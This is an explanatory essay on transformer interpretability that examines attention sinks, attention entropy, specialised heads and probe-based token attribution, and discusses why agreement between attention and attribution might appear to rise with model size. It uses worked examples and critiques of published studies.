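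Comparing two trained models gives only weak evidence about how size affects attention sinks, because sinks can vary a lot between training runs. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained one very small architecture three times with the same data and schedule. The average attention weight on the sink was 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. The first and third are close to the 46.7% that earlier researchers measured in a 15-billion-parameter model, which is about ten thousand times larger than the small one.

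### Whether sink heads do anything

A growing share of sinks might mean that large models have many redundant heads. Sok and colleagues removed heads one at a time from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Removing a head with a high sink score hardly changed accuracy, but removing one with a low score sometimes reduced it. The redundant heads were mostly in the deeper layers.

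Removing many sink heads at once did more damage. Pruning Llama 3.1 8B by 25%, starting with the strongest sinks, lowered its average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests from 0.673 to 0.631 and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.71 to 20.55. The heads therefore mattered more for predicting text than the multiple-choice scores suggest.

A head can also have a high sink score because the text rarely contains what it responds to, as the apostrophe head would on a text with few apostrophes. Larger models might have more heads with rare triggers, in which case a rising sink metric would reflect greater specialisation as well as redundancy. Testing the same heads on text chosen to trigger them would help distinguish specialisation from redundancy.

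### What an average over all heads measures

The share of sinks differs so much that an average over all heads reflects a different mixture in each model. In Llama 3.1, about 550 heads in the 8B model (54%) fall below the sink threshold, compared with about 3,500 in the 405B model (22%).

Suppose that in both models every sink head gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token and 0.01 to the word "river", while every other head gives them 0.2 and 0.3. The averages would then be:

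| Average weight on | 8B | 405B |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "river" | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| All other tokens | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The larger model appears to give "river" less than half as much attention as the smaller one does, but only because the proportions of the two kinds of head have changed; each kind behaves exactly as it does in the smaller model. Reporting sink heads separately would avoid this problem, but would not show whether the remaining weights explain the model's answer.

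### Focused and diffuse heads

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight. If a head gives weights a₁ to a_N to N tokens, its entropy is

H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

Suppose a head can attend to four tokens. If it gives them weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, its entropy is about 0.17. If it gives each of them 0.25, its entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by log N, where N is the number of tokens the head can attend to, puts entropies from texts of different lengths on the same scale from 0 to 1. The result is 0.12 in the first case and 1 in the second.

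Entropy doesn't depend on which token receives the weight. A head that gives 0.97 to "river" has the same entropy as one that gives 0.97 to the start marker, so a fall in entropy can mean either a sharper focus on content or more sinks.

*Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the entropy of every attention head in Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 1.7B, averaged over 11 benchmarks. The larger model is twice as wide, but both have 28 layers with 16 heads each, and their maps of entropy by layer and head looked very similar. Llama 3.2 1B is between the two in size but has 16 layers with 32 heads each, and its pattern was different. The team concludes that entropy patterns are closely related to architecture.

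The comparison shows that nearly tripling the parameter count can leave the attention pattern mostly unchanged. It doesn't establish that the number of layers and heads explains the similarity, because the two Qwen3 models also come from the same developer and generation, and Llama differs from them in training too. A close match between individual heads would be hard to explain by architecture alone, because the numbering of heads is largely arbitrary. When Xu trained the same 51M model from six random seeds, each run used a different set of heads for the same task. If the Qwen3 maps match head by head, the two models may share something else, such as part of their training procedure or a common starting point.

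Diffuse heads can also be important. Chen and colleagues masked four heads in Qwen3 0.6B that had high entropy on every benchmark, and the model's MMLU score fell from 50.5 to 18.0. Masking three low-entropy heads lowered it only to 46.0. But three of the four high-entropy heads were in the first layer and the other was in the second. None of the four random sets used for comparison had more than one head from the first layer, and one set included a high-entropy head. The damage may therefore have come from disrupting the first layer, regardless of its heads' entropy.

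### How entropy changes through the layers

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, measured how much the average entropy of attention heads falls between the first and last layers. They regard this fall as a sign that a model narrows the possibilities as it processes a prompt. The fall was 82% in Pythia 410M and 86% in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, but only 31% in Llama 3.2 1B.

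They attribute the low figure for Llama to grouped-query attention. Each set of keys and values in that model serves four query heads, which could prevent the heads from specialising. The models they tested later make this explanation less convincing:

| Model | Type of attention | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | Ordinary | 82% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | Ordinary | 86% |
| DeepSeek-LLM 7B | Ordinary | 51% |
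| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 query heads share keys and values | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 query heads share keys and values | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5 query heads share keys and values | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16B) | Compressed keys and values | 5% |

Qwen2.5 7B shares keys and values among more heads than Llama does, but its entropy falls twice as much. Its entropy also falls more than that of DeepSeek-LLM 7B, which has no sharing. Within Qwen2.5, the 14B model shares less than the 7B model, and its entropy falls less. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that depth explains the smaller fall, because the 14B model has 48 layers and the 7B model has 28, so the focusing could be spread over more layers. But that alone would not reduce the total fall between the first and last layers.

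Parameter count doesn't explain the size of the fall any better. The fall is smaller in the larger Qwen2.5 model, but Phi-2 and Pythia 410M have nearly the same figure, even though Phi-2 is more than six times as large. The paper's text describes the focusing in Pythia 12B as stronger than in the 410M model, but its summary table lists the change only as "non-monotone".

Sinks could also explain part of these reductions. Xu found no first-token heads in the first two layers of any model tested, and Sok and colleagues found the most sinks in deep layers. If four out of five heads in the last layer gave nearly all their weight to the first token, the average entropy there would be about 80% lower than if those heads were as diffuse as the rest. Attention would then look strongly focused even if no head had become better at finding relevant content. Measuring entropy after excluding the first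 token and rescaling the other weights would test this.

### The share of specialised heads

Xu also estimated how many heads have an identifiable function. Xu first ranked heads by how many directions their outputs used across different inputs, added up over training. This ranked heads whose output varied with the content of the text above those that always produced nearly the same output. Xu then checked whether each of the top heads attended mainly to one type of target, such as the previous token, the current token, the first token, or the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (induction). To count as specialised, a head had to give its target at least 30 times the weight expected from uniform attention.

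| Model | Specialised heads | Share of total | Heads checked | Total heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 28 | 19.4% | 30 | 144 |
| Pythia 160M | 27 | 18.8% | 30 | 144 |
| Pythia 410M | 65 | 16.9% | 80 | 384 |

Xu concludes that the share of specialised heads stays at about 17–19% across an eightfold range of model sizes. However, these three models span only a 3.3-fold range, and the narrow band is mostly a product of the method. Xu checked only the top-ranked heads, about 20.8% of the heads in each model, so the share could not be higher than that and would be slightly lower as long as most of them passed. In Pythia 410M, at least 70% of all heads are first-token heads, which count as specialised. Applying the same rule to every head would therefore give that model a share of at least 70%, not 17%.

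Xu also used a method that avoids the cutoff, counting heads that attended to induction targets more strongly than to 99% of randomly chosen positions. These made up 18.1% of heads in Pythia 160M and 18.5% in Pythia 410M, but 25.8% in Pythia 1B, 4.7% in OLMo 1B and 27.3% in OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token. Xu describes the band as holding within a model family, not universally. But Pythia 1B falls outside it despite being in the same family as the two smaller models, so there is no good reason to extrapolate the figure beyond 410M parameters, let alone to hundreds of billions.

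Induction depended on only a few heads. Xu found 11 heads in Pythia 410M that gave induction targets at least 50 times the uniform attention weight, and removing them lowered accuracy on an induction test from 3.7% to zero. Pythia 1B had only three such heads. Removing them lowered accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, while removing three random heads from the same layers did not lower it. The 1B model has more than twice as many parameters as the 410M model but only a third as many heads, so in this pair the number of induction heads rose with the total number of heads, not with the parameter count.

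## What does agreement between attention and probe attribution show?

Researchers can score how much each token contributed to a linear probe's prediction, then check whether the high-scoring tokens also received a lot of attention. The attention weights are part of the formula for the score, so the two could agree to some extent even if attention had nothing to do with the information the probe uses. A closer match in larger models would therefore not be enough to show that they attend more to the content that matters.

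### From a probe's prediction to a score for each token

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, developed a score of this kind for relations between named things, such as a bridge and the river it crosses. Their prompt contains a sentence with both names blanked out and asks the model to write the full sentence. For a sentence about Tower Bridge, they would supply the answer as far as "Tower Bridge crosses the" and record every attention head's output just before the model names the river. They then use a linear probe to identify the relation from those outputs.

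Each head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to:

Δ_h = Σ_j a_h(j) · O_h v_h(j)

Because the output projection is linear, the output of head h is exactly a sum of one term per token. The term for token j is a_h(j) · O_h v_h(j), where a_h(j) is the head's attention weight on token j, v_h(j) is that token's value vector, and O_h is the head's output projection.

The probe gives each relation a score, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of entries from the heads' outputs, and predicts the relation with the highest score. If it predicts "crosses", the next step is to find what separated "crosses" from the other relations. Popovič and Färber take the probe's weights for "crosses" and subtract an average of its weights for the others:

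d = w_crosses − Σ_c π_c w_c

The sum runs over all the other relations. The numbers π_c add up to 1 and are largest for the relations the probe scored closest to its top choice. One relation in the data is "located in or next to body of water". If the probe ranked that relation second, well ahead of the rest, d mostly measures what distinguishes crossing the water from being near it.

The contrast direction d has one entry for each input to the probe, so it can be cut into pieces d_h, one for each head. The contribution of a head is then

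HeadScore(h) = d_h · Δ_h

and the contribution of a token, added up over all heads, is

TokenScore(j) = Σ_h d_h · [a_h(j) · O_h v_h(j)]

A positive score is evidence for the predicted relation, and a negative score is evidence against it. The HeadScores sum to the same total as the TokenScores. Apart from the probe's constants, this total is the predicted relation's lead over the weighted average of the other relations.

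### The attention weight inside the score

The attention weight is a single number, so it can move to the front of each term:

TokenScore(j) = Σ_h a_h(j) · g_h(j), where g_h(j) = d_h · O_h v_h(j)

The factor g measures how strongly the content the head can take from token j points in the probe's direction. The attention weight determines how much of that content the head takes. A token therefore needs both aligned content and attention from the head to get a high score.

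Suppose a single head attends to three tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| "bridge" | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| "crosses" | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

The scores rank the tokens in the reverse order of the attention weights. If g were 0.5 for all three tokens, the scores would be 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, and would agree perfectly with attention. But the content of the tokens would then give the probe no information about which of them mattered.

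Agreement can also appear when g varies but has no connection with attention. The three values of g in the table can be assigned to the three tokens in six ways. Over all six, the rank correlation between attention and g averages zero, but the rank correlation between attention and the score averages 0.17. The effect is larger when g varies less. If g is always positive and unrelated to attention, the correlation between the logarithms of the attention weight and the score is

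σ_a / √(σ_a² + σ_g²)

where σ_a and σ_g are the standard deviations of log a and log g. This is 0.71 if the two vary equally and 0.89 if log a varies twice as much as log g.

The built-in correlation disappears if g is unrelated to attention and averages zero. It returns if researchers discard the negative scores or take absolute values. Popovič and Färber hide negative TokenScores in some figures, which is reasonable for showing evidence for a prediction but would inflate the correlation with attention.

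TokenScore should include the attention weight, because a token with a weight of zero contributes nothing through that head. But including the weight means the score can't independently confirm that the right tokens received high attention. A fairer test would compare attention with g inside each head, to see whether the head gives more weight to tokens whose content favours the predicted relation. Alternatively, researchers could shuffle g among the tokens of each head, recompute the TokenScores, and use the agreement that remains as a permutation null.

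### Results from three sizes of Llama

Popovič and Färber tested instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, along with Qwen3 4B. In the easier task, the probe had to choose between five relations after training on five examples of each. In the harder one, it had to choose between 16. The table also gives the F1 score for the "crosses" relation alone in the harder task:

| Model | Accuracy, 5 relations | F1, 16 relations | F1, "crosses" |
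|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.26% | 68.0% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.06% | 70.0% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.09% | 72.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.66% | 66.8% | 82.4% |

On the easier task, accuracy hardly changed with size, and the difference between the 3B and 8B models was much smaller than the variation of about 0.2 points between random seeds. On the harder task, accuracy rose more clearly, by about four points from 1B to 8B. But the probe identified "crosses" equally well at all three sizes, so the improvement came from other relations, such as a singer's voice type.

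The ranking of the models also depends on how the researchers built the probe. It read only the 3,000 entries of the heads' outputs that best separated each relation from the others in the training examples. When it read 200 entries per relation instead, the smallest model was the most accurate in the easier task, with 86.63% at 1B compared with 84.03% at 8B.

With only one training example per relation, accuracy dropped to between 38% and 43% for the three Llama models. The selection step probably caused this drop. When there are five examples, one for each relation, a random entry has a one in five chance of being highest for the right example. The 1B model's heads have about a million output entries, so about 200,000 would pass that test by luck. Probes that read the combined output of all heads in a layer, which has far fewer entries to choose from, reached 59% to 66% with one example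 per relation. The accuracy of these probes therefore depends on the selection rule and the number of examples as well as the model.

Popovič and Färber then used TokenScore to check whether the probes relied on surface cues. For each relation, they used TF-IDF, a standard word-counting method, to find the tokens that were common in its training examples and uncommon in those of other relations. They calculated the rank correlation between these lexical scores and the TokenScores. They also counted a wrong prediction as consistent with a lexical shortcut if the correlation was at least 0.30 and at least half of the positive TokenScore fell on characteristic tokens:

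| Model | Correlation with lexical cues | Errors consistent with a lexical shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.115 | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.105 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.095 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.099 | 5.9% |

The popular account of abstraction predicts that both measures will fall as the Llama models grow, and they do, but the changes are tiny. Suspicious errors fell from about 2.5% to 1.5% of all test sentences. The two measures also aren't independent, because the correlation is part of the definition of a suspicious error.

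Three models are too few to establish a trend. If size had no effect, any given measure would still fall in order of size one time in six. The three Llama models also aren't independent, because the 1B and 3B models derive from the 8B one. Popovič and Färber conclude that lexical cues may contribute to the probes' decisions but don't seem to be the main influence. They don't claim that size reduces reliance on cues.

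Even that conclusion depends on what counts as a cue. The lexical analysis treats both "crosses" and "bridge" as cues for the "crosses" relation, but "crosses" states the relation, while "bridge" only tends to accompany it. The analysis therefore can't distinguish good evidence from a shortcut. It would also miss a probe's reliance on a misleading word that didn't appear in the training examples. A more direct test would be a sentence about a bridge over a railway beside a river, where the bridge doesn't cross the river.

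Popovič and Färber do not report how closely TokenScore agrees with attention at any model size. They compare the two only in example sentences, which they colour by score. From such examples, they judge that TokenScore picks out relation words, such as "crosses", more often than average attention does. It also gives raised scores to "bridge". In several figures they leave the first token out of the colour scale for attention because its weight is much larger than the others, as is usual for an attention sink. The examples illustrate how the score works, but they provide no evidence that agreement increases with model size.

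### A score for the probe, not the model

Popovič and Färber point out that the scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation, which never uses the probe's weights. The probe might recognise the relation from "crosses" while the model names the Thames because it has memorised that Tower Bridge and the Thames go together. In that case "crosses" would have a high TokenScore, but removing it would not change the model's answer.

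Similar caution applies to HeadScore. For some relations, a few heads account for nearly all the absolute HeadScore, and probes tend to identify those relations more precisely. This could be because the model handles such relations in a few specialised heads, or because a few entries were enough for the probe to identify them.

In 2024, Chughtai and others split each head's output by source token, as TokenScore does, but measured each part's direct effect on the model's next-token scores instead of a probe's. This removes the dependence on a trained probe, but the attention weight would still be a factor in the calculation, so agreement with attention would still be partly built in.

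A score for one token can also include content that came from others. Earlier layers may copy information about "bridge" into the position of "crosses". When a late layer then takes information from that position, TokenScore credits all of it to "crosses". *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the middle layers, a position's hidden state has become much less similar to the embedding of its original token. A high score for a position in a late layer is therefore weak evidence about the word printed there, although the token's identity could survive in a few directions of the hidden state as other information is added.

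They also found that attention maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the token embeddings or added noise to the attention scores. So a reader who sees a plausible link between "bridge" and "crosses" in an example figure can't tell from its appearance alone whether the model depends on that link.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers debated whether attention explains a model's output before large language models became common. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied small networks for tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. Their main type of network was a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions and gives each word a state that depends on the surrounding words. A single attention layer then averages these states.

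They first compared each word's attention weight with its gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in that word. The average Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Attention weights correlated about as weakly with the effect of deleting each word. Gradients and deletion effects correlated considerably more strongly with each other.

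In a simpler network, where each word's state depended only on that word, the correlation with gradients was between 0.48 and 0.84. The mathematics explains much of this difference. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they calculated the gradients. In the simple network, the gradient for word t is therefore

gradient(t) = s · a(t) · u(t)

where a(t) is the attention weight, u(t) is the effect of the word's own state on the output, and s is the same for every word. This has the same form as one head's part of a TokenScore, with attention as a factor. In the BiLSTM, changing one word alters the states of its neighbours too, so the gradient also contains their attention weights and the direct connection weakens.

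In the simple network, the effect of deleting a word also depends on its attention weight. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, deleting word t shifts the average state by an amount proportional to a(t)/(1 − a(t)). Deletion is an intervention, so in a network that keeps words separate, attention does limit how much each word can matter. Transformers are more like the BiLSTM because they mix information between tokens in every layer.

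In their second test, Jain and Wallace checked whether different attention weights would have changed the network's prediction. In one negative film review, the network attended strongly to "waste", but they found other weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. Randomly rearranging the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that if such different weights give the same prediction, neither set can be trusted to show which words were responsible for it.

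Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to this second argument. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained network would produce the replacements. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, so there are many ways to combine the states into a similar output. Finding another possible explanation doesn't show that the original one is false.

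They also found that some of the tasks didn't need attention. When they forced the network to attend equally to every word, its F1 score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On medical records of possible diabetes patients, it fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706. Researchers can't learn much about attention by rearranging the weights in a task where equal weights work about as well.

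To test whether learned weights carry useful information, they transferred them to a simpler network that processed each word separately. They compared these with equal weights, and with alternative weights from a second network, which they had trained to make similar predictions with different attention:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
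|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the alternative network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, but only slightly on short film reviews. The alternative weights did much worse on three of the four tasks, so they weren't equally good accounts of which words mattered. On the fourth, the anaemia task, they did as well as the original weights.

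The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Attention weights contain some information about which words matter, but they don't reliably rank words by their effect on the output. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar view by altering the attention weights in trained text classifiers. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance, and found cases where gradients predicted the effects of these changes better than attention weights did.

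*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this evidence comes from networks with one attention mechanism. A large language model can have thousands of attention heads, so researchers who want one attention score per token have to decide how to combine the heads' scores.

### Learning how much each head counts

The simplest method is to average the weights over all heads, which treats a head that barely affects the answer like one that determines it. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learned a coefficient for each head from the effects of removing tokens. Their method, AT2, gives token j the score

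AT2(j) = Σ_h θ_h · a_h(j)

where θ_h is the coefficient for head h. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and blocked attention to a random half of the tokens 32 times in each. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted how these removals changed the probability of the model's original response.

This formula is very similar to the one for TokenScore. TokenScore multiplies each attention weight by g_h(j), which comes from the probe and varies from token to token, while AT2 multiplies it by a single coefficient per head, learned from changes in the model's output. AT2's coefficients therefore don't depend on what each token contains, but they are based on the model's behaviour.

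Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on new examples by removing the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences and measuring how much less probable the response became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 beat average attention and a gradient method on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7B reasoning model, and did about as well as methods that carry out many removals for every new example. Average attention was particularly poor on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, that model answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. The head with the largest coefficient attended to the relevant distances in the match report, while average attention scored an apparently arbitrary token highest.

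These results are better evidence for attention than agreement with TokenScore would be, because the researchers didn't use the attention weights to measure the effect of removing tokens. Coefficients learned from a general set of examples also worked about as well as ones learned for a particular task, so they weren't just fitted to one dataset. But predicting the effect of removing tokens doesn't show what information a head carries.

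Research on models that process images shows why the coefficients matter. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, tested ten models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on naming the main object in a photograph. Removing image information from one head at a time revealed little. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the score for the correct answer. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe this as a general problem when several heads perform the same function.

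Kim and colleagues therefore removed image information from a random 75% of the heads, repeated this 10,000 times for each photograph, and used linear regression to estimate how much each head contributed. The estimates predicted the effects of new removals well, with an average R² of at least 0.77 in every model, but they did not correlate significantly with how much attention the heads gave to the image. In the LLaVA models, for instance, many early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed almost nothing to the answer.

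The result was different for individual parts of the image. The team summed the attention weights of the important heads, weighting each head by its estimated contribution, and compared the total for each image token with the effect of removing that token. The correlation was 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Many tokens with high attention still had little effect, including some that were probably attention sinks. Attention therefore helped indicate which tokens mattered, but only after interventions had shown which heads to count.

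A similar comparison could show whether HeadScore measures anything about the model. If the heads with high HeadScores also had large AT2 coefficients on the same prompts, the probe would probably be using heads that affect the answer. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison at several sizes within one family to learn whether the match improves with scale. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested only one size from each family.

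## What else could make that agreement rise with model size?

Suppose a researcher calculates TokenScores for the same sentences at several model sizes, correlates them with average attention, and finds that the correlation is higher in the larger models. Part of any such correlation is automatic, because the attention weight is a factor in TokenScore. The increase could also have several causes that have nothing to do with larger models attending more to the words that matter:

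| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Less noisy probe | Retrained probes give more consistent token scores in larger models | Average several probes per model until reliability is equal |
| Token position and recency | Agreement changes when the relevant words move | Subtract the average effect of position, or move the words |
| Attention sinks | The trend depends on how the analysis treats the first token | Analyse the first token and sink heads separately |
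| Selection among more heads and layers | The trend shrinks on new texts or with equal numbers of candidates | Fix the heads in advance and sample equal numbers |
| Higher task accuracy | The trend disappears among prompts that every model answers correctly | Compare those prompts, and match models by loss |
| Different training data | Agreement changes with the training text at a fixed size | Train every size on the same text |
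| Too few models | New training runs put the sizes in a different order | Train several models of each size |

### A less noisy probe

A probe trained on a few sentences would give somewhat different token scores if the researcher retrained it on other sentences. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variation between tokens that would reappear after retraining. Noise weakens correlations. If the errors in two measurements are independent, Spearman's attenuation formula from 1904 gives

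observed r = true r × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Agreement can appear to rise with model size if probe scores are more reliable in larger models. Suppose the true correlation between attention and probe attribution is 0.5 in every model, and the attention measurements have a reliability of 0.9. If the probe scores have a reliability of 0.4 in a small model, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.30. If their reliability is 0.8 in a large model, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.8), or 0.42, which is about 40% higher.

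Probes quite likely become more reliable with model size. Wu and Wei found that probes on larger models need fewer labels to approach their lowest error. The trend was regular enough that formulas fitted to smaller models predicted the error on a larger one. But two probes can predict the same labels while relying on different tokens, so accuracy doesn't establish reliability. To measure reliability directly, researchers would need to train probes on separate samples of sentences and correlate their token scores.

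Averaging several probes reduces the noise. If one probe has reliability ρ and the errors are independent, the average of K probes has reliability

Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Averaging six probes that each have a reliability of 0.4 therefore gives a reliability of 0.8. In the example, averaging six probes for the small model would raise its observed correlation to 0.42 and remove the apparent effect of size. Each probe needs its own sample of sentences, since probes trained on the same sentences share some of their errors.

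Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in Spearman's formula is riskier, because an estimated reliability can be close to zero. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tried this with two measures of how difficult each training image was for an image classifier. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude, which is impossible. They proved that the expected squared error of this correction is infinite, even if researchers estimate the correlation and the reliabilities from separate training runs. Their alternative corrects the correlation only when both reliabilities pass a significance test, then divides by upper confidence bounds instead of the estimates.

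Researchers can also use the formula to calculate how much noise could change an observed correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) did this when studying which questions models answer differently if the prompt contains irrelevant text. On one benchmark, noise could lower a true correlation of 0.30 between models only to about 0.22, so it couldn't explain the near-zero correlations in the data. In our example, doubling the probe's reliability can multiply the observed correlation by at most √2, or about 1.41, so a larger increase would need another cause.

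The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for attention and TokenScore. If the wording of a prompt shifts a head's attention, it affects both measurements and can raise their correlation. Li and Ni found a similar problem with two difficulty measures, whose errors correlated at 0.28 when both came from the same training run, so they took the measures from different runs. Researchers could similarly measure attention on one prompt and TokenScore on another that contains the same sentence but words the instructions differently.

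### Position and recency

Attention weights depend on where a token is as well as what it means. Besides attention sinks on the first few tokens, *Speculative Prefill* (2025) describes a bias towards tokens near the end. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), small attention networks developed sinks on the first token even though their data had no position bias and the networks had no explicit information about position.

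Probe attribution can depend on position too. Popovič and Färber read the heads' outputs at the name of the river, and in their prompts the word "crosses" often comes shortly before it. A head that favours recent tokens would then give "crosses" a lot of attention, and the probe would find useful evidence there.

If attention and attribution each correlate with recency at 0.6 and have no other connection, they correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If a larger model differs only in having a stronger recency bias, which raises both correlations with recency to 0.8, the agreement between attention and attribution rises to 0.64.

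In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) made a closely related comparison. They measured how strongly each token in a document influences a model's predictions, using the derivatives of the output logits with respect to the token's embedding, and compared this with the average attention the token receives. To remove the effect of position, they ranked both measures and subtracted the average rank in each of 50 position bins. Over 85 documents, the correlation in Qwen2.5 0.5B was 0.635. It was 0.022 when they took attention from one document and influence from another, so position no longer produced much agreement.

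Subtracting the effect of position can also remove some real agreement, because important words often occur in typical places. A cleaner test is to move the words, for example by comparing "The bridge crosses the river" with "Crossing the river is a bridge". The researcher could then check whether attention and attribution both move with the verb.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink can raise or lower the correlation. Suppose a text has 20 ordinary tokens whose attention and attribution are uncorrelated, plus a start marker that acts as the sink. If the marker is 3 standard deviations above the other tokens' average on both measures, the Pearson correlation over all 21 tokens is 0.30. At 10 standard deviations, it is 0.83. A larger model with stronger sinks could therefore show much more agreement without any change in the other tokens.

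Now suppose attention and attribution correlate at 0.5 among the ordinary tokens, but the marker's attribution is average. If the marker's attention is 10 standard deviations above average, including it lowers the correlation to 0.21. This case may be more common, because sinks usually contribute little content. Rank correlations are much less sensitive to a single extreme token, but the problem remains if the analysis pools many texts, each with its own sink.

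Pooling texts can also create agreement. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that the value vectors of sink tokens vary much less than those of other tokens. If a sink's value vector is almost constant, one head's contribution to the sink's TokenScore rises and falls almost exactly with the attention weight. Across many texts, the first tokens can therefore show strong agreement unrelated to content.

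Removing the first token is a sensible check, but the result depends on how the researcher treats the remaining weights. If they leave them unchanged, a head that was mostly attending to the sink has little effect on the average. If they rescale each head's remaining weights to sum to 1, the small weights of an inactive head count as much as those of an active one. Maiorca and colleagues instead multiplied each weight by the length of the vector that the head writes from that token, which reduces the influence of sinks with small value vectors. Without this weighting, the correlation between attention and influence fell from 0.635 to 0.534.

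### More heads to choose from

Researchers often report the head or layer with the best agreement, and larger models have more candidates. Pythia 70M has 48 attention heads and Pythia 12B has 1,440. For a text of 50 tokens, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the heads were independent and none had any real agreement, the best of 48 would score roughly 0.3 on average, and the best of 1,440 roughly 0.45. Similarity scores that take the highest value over many pairs of layers have the same problem.

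Choosing the best head by its average score over 100 texts reduces these chance scores to about 0.03 and 0.05. To remove them, researchers can select heads on some texts and measure agreement on others. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) did this when studying attention during simple games. It selected and evaluated heads on separate blocks of conversation, so no trial was used for both, and it kept the same heads for all games within a block.

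Even on held-out texts, however, comparing each model's best head favors the larger model. If heads really vary in their agreement, the best of 1,440 will usually have higher agreement than the best of 48, even if the typical head is the same in both models. This advantage is a real property of the larger model, but it comes from having more heads rather than better ones. Repeatedly drawing 48 heads at random from the larger model and taking the best of each sample would show how much of the difference is due to the number of heads.

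### Accuracy and predictions

Larger models also answer more prompts correctly, which can raise the average agreement even if agreement stays the same within the correctly answered prompts and within the rest. Suppose agreement is 0.5 on prompts that a model answers correctly and 0.2 on the rest, at every model size. A model with 60% accuracy would have an average agreement of 0.38, and one with 90% accuracy would have 0.47.

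Comparing only the prompts that every model answers correctly removes this effect, but these will mostly be easy prompts, for which a surface cue may be enough. Analysing each relation separately also helps, because probe accuracy varies widely between relations. In Llama 3.1 8B, Popovič and Färber's probes had an F1 score of 99% for the relation between a star and its constellation but only 40% for "part of". The "crosses" relation would be a good test case because its F1 score was nearly the same at all three Llama sizes, so better probe classification could not explain a rise in agreement.

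A more basic problem is that models may agree because they predict well, regardless of how they do it. Maiorca and colleagues measured token influence in Mamba and RWKV-4, which are language models without attention. It agreed with the average attention of other models about as well as a transformer's token influence did. So some of the agreement depends on the text, because certain words matter to any model that predicts well. Among models with the same tokenizer, pairs with more similar next-token predictions also had more similar patterns of attention and influence. Comparing models of different sizes with the same loss would show whether size has any effect beyond improving prediction.

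### Training data and the number of models

Agreement can also rise with model size because developers train their larger models on more or better text. A model trained on many encyclopedia articles may have learned to identify the verb that states a relation, while one trained on short conversations may not have. Researchers can measure the effect of training data by training models of one size on different texts. If changing the text shifts agreement as much as a tenfold increase in parameters does, then comparing models of different sizes trained on different texts provides almost no evidence about the effect of size.

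Even a suite with the same data at every size may contain too few models to rule out chance. Four sizes can be ranked by agreement in 24 ways. If size had no effect and all orders were equally likely, agreement would rise at every step with a probability of 1/24, or about 4%. If the researcher would have been equally interested in a steady fall, the chance of seeing one or the other is 1/12. If they tried ten independent measures of agreement, at least one would rise at every step about 35% of the time.

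Testing more prompts would measure the agreement in each of the four models more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether other training runs would have produced similar agreement.

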